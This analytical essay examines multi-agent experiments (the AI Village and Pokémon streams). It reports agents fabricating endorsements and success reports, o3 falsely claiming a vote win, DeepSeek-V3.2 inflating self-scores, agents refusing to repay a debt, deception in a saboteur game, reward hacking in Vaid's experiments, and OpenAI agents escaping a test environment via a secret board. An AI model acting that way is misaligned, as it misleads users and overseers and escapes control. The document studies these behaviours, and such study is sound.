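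5. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. It also made up one or two other charities that were starting to use it.
6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently made similar claims about Heifer, and added that the charity had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
7. Opus 4.1 at first combined the rejection with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof". Dozens of emails later, it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

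Sonnet 4.5's first step was wrong but had some basis, because a personal refusal is weak evidence that someone looked at the request. Heifer had said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Nothing in the exchange supported the later claims about adoption and worldwide use.

Opus 4.1 is the clearest case of self-deception. Its memory contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, with nothing to reconcile them, so it could have found the truth without looking anything up. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink" because the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in any of the Claude agents' reasoning.

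Giving Opus 4.1 the same memory and asking only whether Heifer had accepted the tool could show more about what went wrong. If it answered no, it could still tell what had happened but was failing to use that knowledge when writing promotional emails. If it answered yes, the false claim had replaced the true one.

Some of the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send over two weeks were for their next goal, promoting a daily puzzle game. The agents made things up again, this time without a confused message from Sonnet 4.5 to start it. Most began accurately and started inventing claims after about five to ten emails. Sonnet 4.5 did so immediately, telling the maker of a gaming channel that it had followed the channel "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up.

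Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until then apparently the most truthful agent in the Village, supplied invented player numbers and teacher testimonials. Its only reasoning about the numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes what a persuasive email should contain without mentioning whether the agent had such figures.

The gradual drift suggests that the agents may have been copying their own earlier emails, much as Gemini seemed to copy its earlier messages, and strengthening the claims a little each time. If so, the claims should stop growing when an agent writes each email in a fresh session.

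Other companies' models sent too few emails to compare fairly with the Claude agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky provisionally named it the Village's most honest agent. GPT-5 also sent seven, but it repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements. The Claude agents sent far more emails and so had far more chances to make false claims, but volume was not the only reason for such claims, since GPT-5 made them in only seven emails.

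### o3's placeholders and its vote count

o3 wrote no outreach emails, but viewers often suspected it of lying to the other agents. Tekofsky thinks much of this came from a habit of filling gaps with invented data. In one case, o3 had a fresh memory and was stuck while creating a Twitter account, so it proposed a made-up username and password to use for the time being. This is harmless unless the words "made up" drop out of the note when the agent shortens its memory.

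The organisers checked how often the agents invented placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. They report that o3 did this often and that none of the others had the habit, but they give no counts. When agents with fresh memories had to make personal websites, o3 made its site about an invented person called Alex Doe. While Tekofsky was writing about the problem, o3 also created "synthetic" data to replace data it could not find. The habit probably explains some of o3's more elaborate inventions, such as the list of 93 contacts.

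It explains the false vote count less well. In spring 2025, while the agents were organising their event in the park, viewers urged them to elect a leader instead of letting o3 carry on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3 and Claude Opus 4 voted against. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 decided it should stay on by default, and wrote a list of pros and cons that favoured doing so.

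Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 reported, without checking, that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

This was a hallucination by the table's standard, though a very convenient one, because o3 had not looked at the result and so its records held nothing that contradicted the claim. It is also not obvious when o3 could have written down a placeholder and then forgotten that it was one. Tekofsky suggests that o3 also had a habit of assuming it was in charge. o3 also claimed to have a phone that the team could rely on for calling venues, and to own a survey account that belonged to Opus 4.

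Tekofsky later said in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that people would consider a human manipulative for behaving like o3. But after looking more closely, Tekofsky thought o3 was "basically fooling itself over time". That explanation seems right for the placeholders. The false vote count is harder to excuse, but a single false count is weak evidence that o3 was trying to keep power.

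### Reports of success

The agents' reports of their own work were often false too, and usually overstated what they had done. During the merchandise contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its shop, but a fan wrote to point out that it had done none of this.

For another goal in 2025, the agents devised a set of tests and took them. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50, but according to AI Digest it had done only a fraction of them. It often described the work instead of doing it, or built a page whose buttons did nothing. It tried one such page, gave up on it, and then reported success and some features that did not exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had no robot and had run no tests.

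Opus 4.1 said it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate about games and recognised when it was making no progress. An agent's honesty in one kind of task therefore does not reliably predict its honesty in another.

Agents also cheated in a computer-security exercise by simply marking its tasks as completed, according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The commenter appears to be a member of the Village team.

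Gemini 2.5 Pro also overstated its results at times, but it was unusual in often reporting that things were worse than they were. Besides the imaginary bugs in its shop, it quit a simple game in which it was doing very well because the page would not scroll, even though there was nothing more on the page to see.

Apart from Gemini's, most of the recorded false reports overstate success. Random mistakes should understate it about as often, which is a good reason to doubt that all the reports are simple errors. But a tendency to overstate success can come from training as well as from a plan to mislead. The organisers may also have noticed overstatements more readily than understatements.

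### The search for stated intent

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, from late 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning a case in which an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then did so. The false claims by o3 and the Claude agents led the organisers to look more systematically. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The project's blog, AI Village, published the result in February 2026.

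The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only what the team had happened to notice. The 64 cases come to about one in 1,700 summaries, so someone who read 500 at random would have about a three in four chance of finding none. Some of the cases involved DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined in December, after the first statement. The models involved also included Gemini 2.5 and a version of GPT-4o.

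Tekofsky told The Cognitive Revolution that the organisers counted a case only if the agent's reasoning showed that it knew the information was untrue and was going to give it anyway. Most of the cases involved saving face. For example, when asked for a document's address, an agent would note that it did not know the address and then make one up. In other cases, the agent realised that it had forgotten or failed to do a task and decided to report something else.

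The figure of one in 1,700 includes many summaries that accompany a mouse click or a typed command, where the agent has nobody to lie to, so it does not measure how often agents lie when they have a reason to. If only one summary in a hundred came before a report to somebody else, and all 64 cases were among those, the rate for those summaries would be about one in 17.

The review could also have missed cases. If a model reasoned, "I can't find the link, so I'll make up a plausible one", the summary might include only that it was providing the link. That would describe the action fairly but leave out the evidence of deception. The model may also not have written down its intention at all. Summaries can add things too. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspected that a summariser was changing the tone of Gemini's reasoning.

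Outside researchers can check many of the agents' claims but not all of their reasoning. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, and advises users to check what agents say against this record. A screenshot can show that an email was never sent, but not whether the agent knew it hadn't been. The dataset omits the raw logs of the organisers' calls to the models, but says vetted researchers may get them separately.

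Tekofsky asked Claude Opus to judge 60 news stories written by the agents, and later found that it had not opened all the links. When Tekofsky gave other models the same job, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that opening 60 links was too much work, and it produced an answer another way. Tekofsky did not consider this intentional deception, but could not have detected the shortcut from the answer alone.

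### Contradictory notes, training or hidden intent?

Contradictory notes explain part of the Heifer case. A model whose memory contains both "rejected" and "social proof" may use whichever suits the email it is writing. But contradictory notes do not explain the invented teachers in the puzzle-game emails, which did not come from any known note.

Agents can hide failures even without months of accumulated notes. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks that the researchers had obstructed, for instance by breaking a tool or asking for a file that could not be downloaded. All 11 agents hid failures. They often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several also created a fake file.

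Training is a likely reason for this. If a developer rewards a model for answers that look successful and checks them imperfectly, the model can learn to make its work look successful when it is not. *AI in 2025*, an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes OpenAI coding agents that altered code during training so that it passed tests it should have failed, and explained in their chains of thought why they wanted to do so. The Village does not reward its agents for success, so such a tendency would have to come from their earlier training. However, nobody has traced a particular false claim in the Village to how a company trained its model.

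Hidden intent is the hardest explanation to rule out. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* used a game with a secret saboteur and found that agents in the Village can deceive when the organisers tell them to. *When Agents Lie* gives some idea of how often models write down plans to deceive. Models played repeated games in which they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the most deceptive settings, their private plans already included breaking more than 90 per cent of the announcements they went on to break. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

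This is some evidence against widespread hidden intent in the Village, because models often write down their plans to mislead. The 64 cases are similar evidence, since those agents openly described their face-saving in their reasoning. But the Village's organisers do not ask agents for a private plan, as the researchers did in the games.

The best explanation for why so many of the false reports are flattering seems to be that training favours apparent success. The agents' notes help explain why some of the false claims persist. A few of the reports were plainly intentionally false, and the available records cannot show how many others were.

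Readers still disagree about whether to call the agents' false statements lies. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one participant thought people there were much too quick to call an untrue statement a lie. Another took a middle position and cited Tekofsky's account of the emails. Tekofsky declined to call the claims in those emails lies, but the comment on Redwood Research's blog cites the same account as an example of agents lying.

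### Whether later models improved

AI Digest concluded that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from early in the year. It cited GPT-5.2, which had joined recently and, unlike o3, had not made up resources.

Claude Opus 4.5 was more willing to doubt itself. In November 2025, another agent could not find a comment that Opus 4.5 remembered answering, so Opus 4.5 checked whether its reply existed. It found an empty reply box and declared a "confirmed hallucination / false completion". But according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, the website's layout had confused it. The page showed a "1" beside the comment icon, but clicking the icon opened a form for a new comment instead of showing the existing one, so Opus 4.5 may have posted its reply after all.

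By August 2026, the organisers had a less encouraging view of the different companies' models. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* says that Gemini models "will casually make up data", although Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier had a reputation for honesty. It also reports that o3 cheated at a personality test in 2025 and that GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026. The organisers had not caught Claude models cheating, although the emails show that these models were not always truthful. They also found that Claude Opus 5, unusually, preferred goals where others could catch it if it cheated.

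DeepSeek-V3.2 duped the other agents at the highest rate the organisers detected. They called it the most misaligned model in the Village, meaning that its behaviour departed furthest from what people want.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's score

From July to November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build as many good relationships as possible with agents outside the Village. It measured its progress by giving itself points, and at one stage reported a relationship quality of "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". Other agents repeatedly warned it against scoring relationships, and it apologised but continued to do so.

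In September, DeepSeek reported that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub and received a reply from a project's maintainer. According to AI Digest's AI-written profile of the agent, Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found no posted comments. DeepSeek then lowered its score from 98 to about 30.

*An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an audit from The Stochastic Parrot, a website that AI models run, reports that the outreach score rose from 35 to 98.2 in less than four hours on 17 September, while DeepSeek's own logs showed no replies from outside. Two other accounts had written the seven comments, all at least nine hours before DeepSeek's own. The day before, a script that was supposed to post a comment had printed "EXECUTING NOW" without contacting GitHub. The "EXECUTED" line in its monitor was just text in the script.

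The audit and the profile differ on whether DeepSeek posted anything. DeepSeek's logs contain links to three comments, but the links no longer work, and the audit could not determine who removed the comments or why. Both sources agree that the seven comments were not DeepSeek's. The fake confirmation also suggests how an agent could unintentionally mislead itself, because a later session might mistake "EXECUTED" for a message from GitHub.

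DeepSeek became more open about its mistakes that autumn. It published a log of corrections, with links and timestamps, and admitted that it had invented categories of evidence in a case study. It also admitted that it had simulated some of the experiments it said it had run for Kimi K2.6, because it had no access to the models involved. On another occasion it withdrew an email that the organisers had already approved, after noticing that the email overstated a claim.

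The underlying model had not changed, so the new habit must have come from its notes, its instructions or the other agents. According to AI Digest's profile, other agents' checks usually revealed the errors. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.5 found a false claim in DeepSeek's final account of its four months of work, and DeepSeek then corrected 27 web pages over several rounds. Later in November it announced that a check of the agents' next project had found "1,059 violations", then admitted that it had used the wrong algorithm.

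## How errors and effort spread in a group

Other agents caught many of DeepSeek-V3.2's false reports in 2026, and an agent working alone would have had no such help. But agents in a shared chat can pass on mistakes as easily as corrections.

### What a shared chat adds

The Village's agents use the chat to divide up work. For the park event in 2025, GPT-4.1 wrote the story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures and o3 looked for a venue. Dividing up work saves time only if the agents pass their results on. Gemini made good pictures with an image generator, but it tried to share one by pasting it into the chat as a long string of characters, which the chat cut off. It then emailed another to all the agents, and none of them used it. According to AI Digest, the organisers found the rest on Gemini's computer after the event.

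Agents also copy what they see others doing, such as choosing a game or tactic, or deciding to stop. Kozobarich noticed that when one agent announced it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same.

Beliefs spread less obviously, through the agents' memories. Each agent reads a claim in the chat and writes it into its own memory. If one later doubts the claim and asks the others, they all agree with it. This looks like confirmation from four witnesses, even though they all got the claim from the same source. Kozobarich connects this with an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which many people share a false memory. Researchers put agents in group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents later adopted the false claims as memories.

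### The list of 93 people

While the agents were preparing the park event, o3 announced that it had a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the agents' story. Having a file with the right name must have made the list seem more real.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents. Viewers repeatedly told them that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. An AI-written summary on AI Digest's site says that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the organisers' help desk. Sonnet's version added three venues. The agents finally accepted that there had been no list.

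In its review of 2025, AI Digest says the search took every agent more than eight hours, and blames "sycophantic agreement". The agents worked two hours a day for four days, so the figure seems to count all their working time in that period and may be a little high. Even so, the total is about 32 agent-hours. By comparison, the agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days.

o3 was unusually prone to inventing things, but it could not have wasted the others' time if they had checked. AI Digest observes that the other agents tended to take statements at face value and record them as facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar influence when its complaints about broken websites led other agents to doubt their own computers. The organisers eventually removed o3 from the Village after months of this, which was a remedy for one source of false claims but not for the others' willingness to believe them.

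### Was this the document they refused to give up?

Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans said the document did not exist, the agents called this gaslighting and cited their logs as evidence, but the logs contained only records of them searching for the document and discussing whether it was real.

This was probably the search for the contact list, though no published account confirms it. The invented document, the group search and the human denials all match. On 13 June 2025, Binksmith also told the agents that a closely related belief, that their sign-up form had received responses and lost them, was "categorically" incorrect. Binksmith said one of them had probably hallucinated it before they all recorded it. o3's later search for a spreadsheet is a worse match because o3 searched alone.

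The accounts differ mainly in the length of the search (one day instead of four) and the ending. AI Digest says the agents gave up and admitted the list had never existed. In a history of the Village, the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 called the incident a "formative moment" in which agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". That copy joined months after the park event and must have relied on records. If the two incidents are the same, the copy turned an embarrassing mistake into a story about standing firm, and future agents may read that version.

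### A pressure campaign

Agents can also spread a misleading interpretation of a real event. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed a stranger about 5,000 units of play money on the prediction site Manifold and had bet the loan on tennis. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, uses the Village's recordings to trace how Claude decided not to repay.

On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 was considering selling its bets at a loss to meet the deadline. Shortly before 2 pm, someone broke into its account and sent most of the money away. GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was to look after the others' wellbeing, began watching Manifold users' messages. At 3:24 pm it decided that three of the users were running a coordinated pressure campaign, and it warned the chat. At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 changed a rule in its notes about ignoring spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from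 loan campaign". The next day it refused to pay even if somebody gave it the full amount.

By then the other agents had adopted GLM-5.2's account. Claude Opus 4.5 found a message it had sent to a Manifold user, passing on a request for Opus 4.6 to repay. The message fitted the account so badly that Opus 4.5 concluded someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 took the supposed impersonation as further evidence of manipulation.

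The observer argues that GLM-5.2's warning helped lead Opus 4.6 to treat repayment as surrender rather than an honest act. The timing supports this, but the break-in alone might have made Opus 4.6 suspicious. Opus 4.6 also had another reason not to repay, since it said that doing so would "gut my balance" and contradict its goal of making money.

### Looking for a saboteur

In March 2026 the organisers gave the agents a reason to distrust one another. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game for the web browser, while any of them might secretly be working against the rest. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules:

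- Each morning, every agent privately rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day.
- A saboteur tried to slip references to eggs into the game. A reference counted if the organisers could recognise it.
- An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed. They had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote, and there could be four meetings a day.
- The agent with the most votes spent the rest of the day in another chat room. A tie meant that nobody left.
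- Everyone revealed their role 15 minutes before the end of the day.

With 12 agents there would be two saboteurs a day on average, but the agents could not know the number on any given day.

Most of the saboteurs did badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. GPT-5.1 planned to write the egg-scanning program so that it could evade the scan later, but then backed out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role and called its refusal ethical, but its reasoning was that the others might vote it out and stop it from working on the game. Opus 4.5 added an omelette and a "dragon nest soufflé". A scanner immediately flagged them, and the group voted Opus 4.5 out within minutes.

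Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got an egg past the other agents, who spent the day congratulating themselves on a perfect defence. Tekofsky says each succeeded on its second try, though the AI-written summary mentions two earlier failures by Opus 4.6 and describes only one. Sonnet 4.5 hid a phoenix among 15 new enemies. A phoenix is a mythical bird that hatches from an egg, so counting it as an egg seems generous. The scanner had caught all six of Opus 4.6's references the day before, including salmon roe and a stew named after Humpty Dumpty. Opus 4.6 realised that the scanner could read only words, so it drew an egg using the numbers that set the curve of a box's corners.

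These two successes show that the models could learn from their own and other agents' failed attempts. The successes are poor evidence about which model deceives best, because the die rolls left agents with unequal chances, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never rolled a one.

The agents' treatment of an innocent player is more worrying. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the uneven indentation in one of GPT-5's scripts into the letters E and G, got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and took this for a hidden egg. The others agreed, and the group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5. GPT-5 apologised, though it had never been a saboteur.

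Even taken at face value, DeepSeek's evidence was worthless, because a random string of 14 letters, each equally likely to be E or G, contains "EGG" about 90 per cent of the time. Any of the agents could have calculated this, or tried the same method on another agent's code.

The group also talked itself out of a correct accusation. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one, and Opus 4.5 noticed immediately. Sonnet 4.5 denied having said it. When Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing private memory with public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt it existed. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

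The rules encouraged saboteurs to lie, so the agents had good reason to be wary of what they were told. But they trusted a pattern that DeepSeek had invented and doubted a message that was in the log. In both cases, an agent's confident tone seems to have swayed them.

One false accusation persisted after the organisers corrected it. The second copy of Opus 4.5 had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day an organiser confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

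### What the group gained

The saboteur game also produced a playable role-playing game with more than 30 systems, such as combat and crafting. Agents reviewed one another's code and added each new kind of egg they caught to a shared scanner. In June 2026 the other agents persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro to test its theory about a hostile adversary, which it had not managed to do by itself for weeks.

Copying helped in the games contest of August 2025, though the agents played poorly. Seven agents had a week to complete as many online games as possible, and Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* counts no wins. An AI-written summary credits several, apparently because it relied on the agents' own reports. Claude Opus 4 did comparatively well at 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together to double them. The game suits a clumsy agent because it needs only four keys and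 even random presses make progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already tried and given up on chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper, copied Opus 4's choice of game and beat its best score by 3,076 to 3,036.

AI Digest says that agents who copied in this way scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried. The comparison is useful because only the sharing of information was meant to differ, but AI Digest gives no scores or number of runs. Whether copying helps also depends on which agent is copied. Grok 4 briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, where GPT-5's moves were probably no better than random.

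The organisers have also given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, and report that it was typically "similarly effective to the whole village". If so, the other agents made the work considerably more expensive without improving the result much. This is plausible for the first fundraiser, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. But AI Digest does not say which goals it repeated or how it judged effectiveness, so the finding is closer to an informed impression than a measurement.

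Controlled research has produced similar results. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single agents that had the same instructions, tools and computing budget. As its title indicates, a strong enough model may gain nothing from working in a group. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* similarly reports that, with some exceptions, teams mostly look better because they use more computing power. The Village's groups also used more computing power than a single agent, which makes their failure to do clearly better more striking.

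### An experiment on copied cheating

The Village has been run only once, so nobody can say what the agents would have done if o3 had never mentioned a list. Vaid (2026) tested a related question in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by controlling what agents saw of one another's work. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

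Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test was wrong, so a correct solution failed it. For example, a problem might ask for the sum of two numbers while a test expected 2 + 2 to give 5. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. It could also cheat by adding a special rule that returned 5 for that case, which the instructions explicitly forbade. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

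In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which was usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Vaid changed one thing at a time. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Change | Model | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
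| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |
| An accepted cheat on the previous problem, same conversation | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 70% |
| An accepted cheat on the previous problem, new agent with notes only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 39% |

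Seeing another agent cheat has a very large effect, but some Luna agents cheated without seeing it done. Only 7 per cent cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent in the first round of a team experiment, before there was any cheating to copy. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

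Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 20 per cent of warned agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the cheat gives them a method. Both explanations are probably right, since the label alone made a large difference, but most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected".

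Vaid also planted a cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But whether cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, which made up a third of the network sessions.

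Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This fits the Village organisers' experience of Claude models, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments make it more credible that one agent's behaviour can change a whole group, but they involved copied code rather than false beliefs. The two cases may differ most in the effect of notes: Vaid's agents passed on little of their cheating through them, whereas the Village's agents sustained their belief in the contact list by writing it into their memories. A note about the list gives an agent something to look for in its next session, while a note about a finished programming problem may give it no reason to cheat on the next one.

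### The Hugging Face comparison

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the Village's organisers argued on the AI Village blog that people could have predicted much of the agents' group behaviour by watching the Village.

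The organisers list more than a dozen parallels between the Village's agents and OpenAI's. In both groups, agents appointed themselves leaders, divided up work, left notes for one another and drifted from their assigned goals. In January 2026, when the Village's goal was to elect a leader, all the GPT agents instead ran an infrastructure team for the election. OpenAI's agents also accepted questionable instructions from one another. The organisers compare this with a goal in which the Village's agents had to train a model to be their leader. GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification, and Opus 4.7 immediately agreed to it and expanded it. The organisers called the resulting leader "a barking simpleton" in the headline of their post about it.

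The Village had 27 agents, each a different model, with a public chat, internet access and an address they could write to for help. OpenAI was running about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly on separate tasks, and had not given them internet access or a way to communicate. The Village's agents talked because the organisers had put them in a chat, so nobody could have predicted from their conversations that isolated agents would find their own way to communicate.

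The organisers acknowledge that "hindsight is 20/20" and that they picked observations to match the incident. This is a serious weakness, because almost any group has leaders and divides its work, and the Village has produced so much material that a search would probably find a parallel for most things. They also say they had not seen agents abandon their stated goals to pursue the collective's interests, which was one of the most alarming features of the incident. Their more modest claim, that they were less surprised than most people, is easier to accept. Predictions published before the incident would have been much stronger evidence.

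It is also unclear how much OpenAI's agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So the board may have brought together agents already inclined to misbehave, as well as persuading others to do so. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

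## What observers concluded and what controlled tests add

Neither the Pokémon streams nor the AI Village had the kind of controls Vaid used, and people who watched the same runs reached very different conclusions about how capable the agents were.

### Slow play and steady gains

*On getting unstuck* drew lessons for people from Claude's eventual win. One commenter doubted that most people had anything to learn from it, and thought Claude must have "some unusual deficiency" that made it worse at this kind of problem than most small children.

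Others cared more about how much further each model got than the one before than about how well it played. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, from early 2026, calls the Claude stream the best test of underlying progress, because the harnesses on similar streams gave their models much more help. One reader of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* wondered whether Anthropic had started training its models for the game after the publicity, which would have spoiled that test. Another replied that the company would have done so earlier, and that the latest gain seemed similar to all the previous ones. That reply is reasonable, but only Anthropic could confirm it.

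The two views are compatible, since a model can play worse than a child and still be improving quickly. But both depend on when the observer looks. Two more months of play made many conclusions of an earlier post about the same model out of date, which prompted the follow-up post. By 29,000 steps, Opus 4.5 had become the first Claude model to get past the Rocket Hideout, but by 230,000 steps it had spent nearly half its time in one ruined house.

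It is also unclear how well a model's Pokémon results reflect its other abilities. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 other tests. Two underlying factors explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores on the other tests, so scores on a few of them are enough to predict the rest. The same two factors explained only 27 per cent of the variation in battle results. Sixteen models is a small sample, and battles are only part of the game, but this is a good reason not to judge agents' general ability by how well they play Pokémon.

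### Forecasts of Claude's win

The forecasting site Metaculus combines people's estimates of when an event will happen. Its question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025, within weeks of the stream's start. Early on, five forecasters gave a median date of 13 July 2025, with half the probability between 12 June and 4 September and 4.9 per cent after the end of the year. Later, with eight forecasters, the estimate moved past 31 December 2025, the last date the question covered. Claude beat the game in May 2026, ten months after the early median.

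One viewer, commenting on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, took part of the blame because they had regularly posted progress reports and personal impressions for the other forecasters. So few people were taking part that one enthusiast could sway the result.

The same viewer thought forecasters had done very well on a new question for 2026, and another person noted that since February the forecasters had mostly expected a win in May or June. This forecast was easier, though, because by early 2026 Opus 4.5 had all eight badges and only Victory Road and the final battles were left, while in March 2025 no Claude model had more than three badges.

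In January 2026, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence gave an 80 per cent chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and no more help than the Claude stream gave. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted this as achieved by 13 August, citing Opus 4.7's win and Fable 5's win in *FireRed*, so the forecast was, if anything, too cautious. A harder forecast, that an AI would win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice, had a 20 per cent chance and had not come true.

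According to the post, Fable 5 won in about 50 hours, not far from a child's time. At the pace of Hu's run in the fan-made game, roughly 230 turns an hour, that would be about 11,500 turns, well below Hu's estimate for all of *FireRed*. The post also lists about 112,000 steps for Opus 4.7. That figure may be a mix-up, since Opus 4.5 spent the same number in the Cinnabar Mansion and the author delegated much of the scoring to AI models.

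The author goes further and suggests that Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child would. The author assumes that a child's brain performs about a million billion operations a second and that a leading model performs about 400 billion per token. On those figures, a child who finishes in 30 hours does as much computing as a model that processes 270 million tokens. But the calculation leaves out training, when Fable 5 learned much of the game's story.

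### A qualitative benchmark, or more hype?

Kokotajlo called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can do and what they tend to do. He compared it to the pictures that successive versions of an image generator make from the same prompt, where anyone can see the improvement without a score. The analogy fits the Claude stream, where each model played the same game, better than the Village, where the goals keep changing. Even when the organisers repeated the fundraiser, the conditions were different because viewers could no longer write in the chat.

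A critic on LessWrong replied that AI did not lack hype, since people could already see chatbots and image generators getting better and companies worked hard on flashy demonstrations. The critic also thought the case for funding the Village rested on "too many unwarranted assumptions", and pointed to a story Kokotajlo had written to illustrate how the project might develop. In it, the agents gain a million fans and end up campaigning for a pause in AI development. The critic argued that if that was the hope, donors should pay human campaigners instead.

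Kokotajlo answered that the campaign was just a funny thing that might happen, and that the main value lay in what people would learn. Kokotajlo expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The critic had a point about the story, which was set in a world where AI develops very fast. In the story, the agents were receiving donations at a rate of six figures a year by early 2026, whereas the real agents raised $510.

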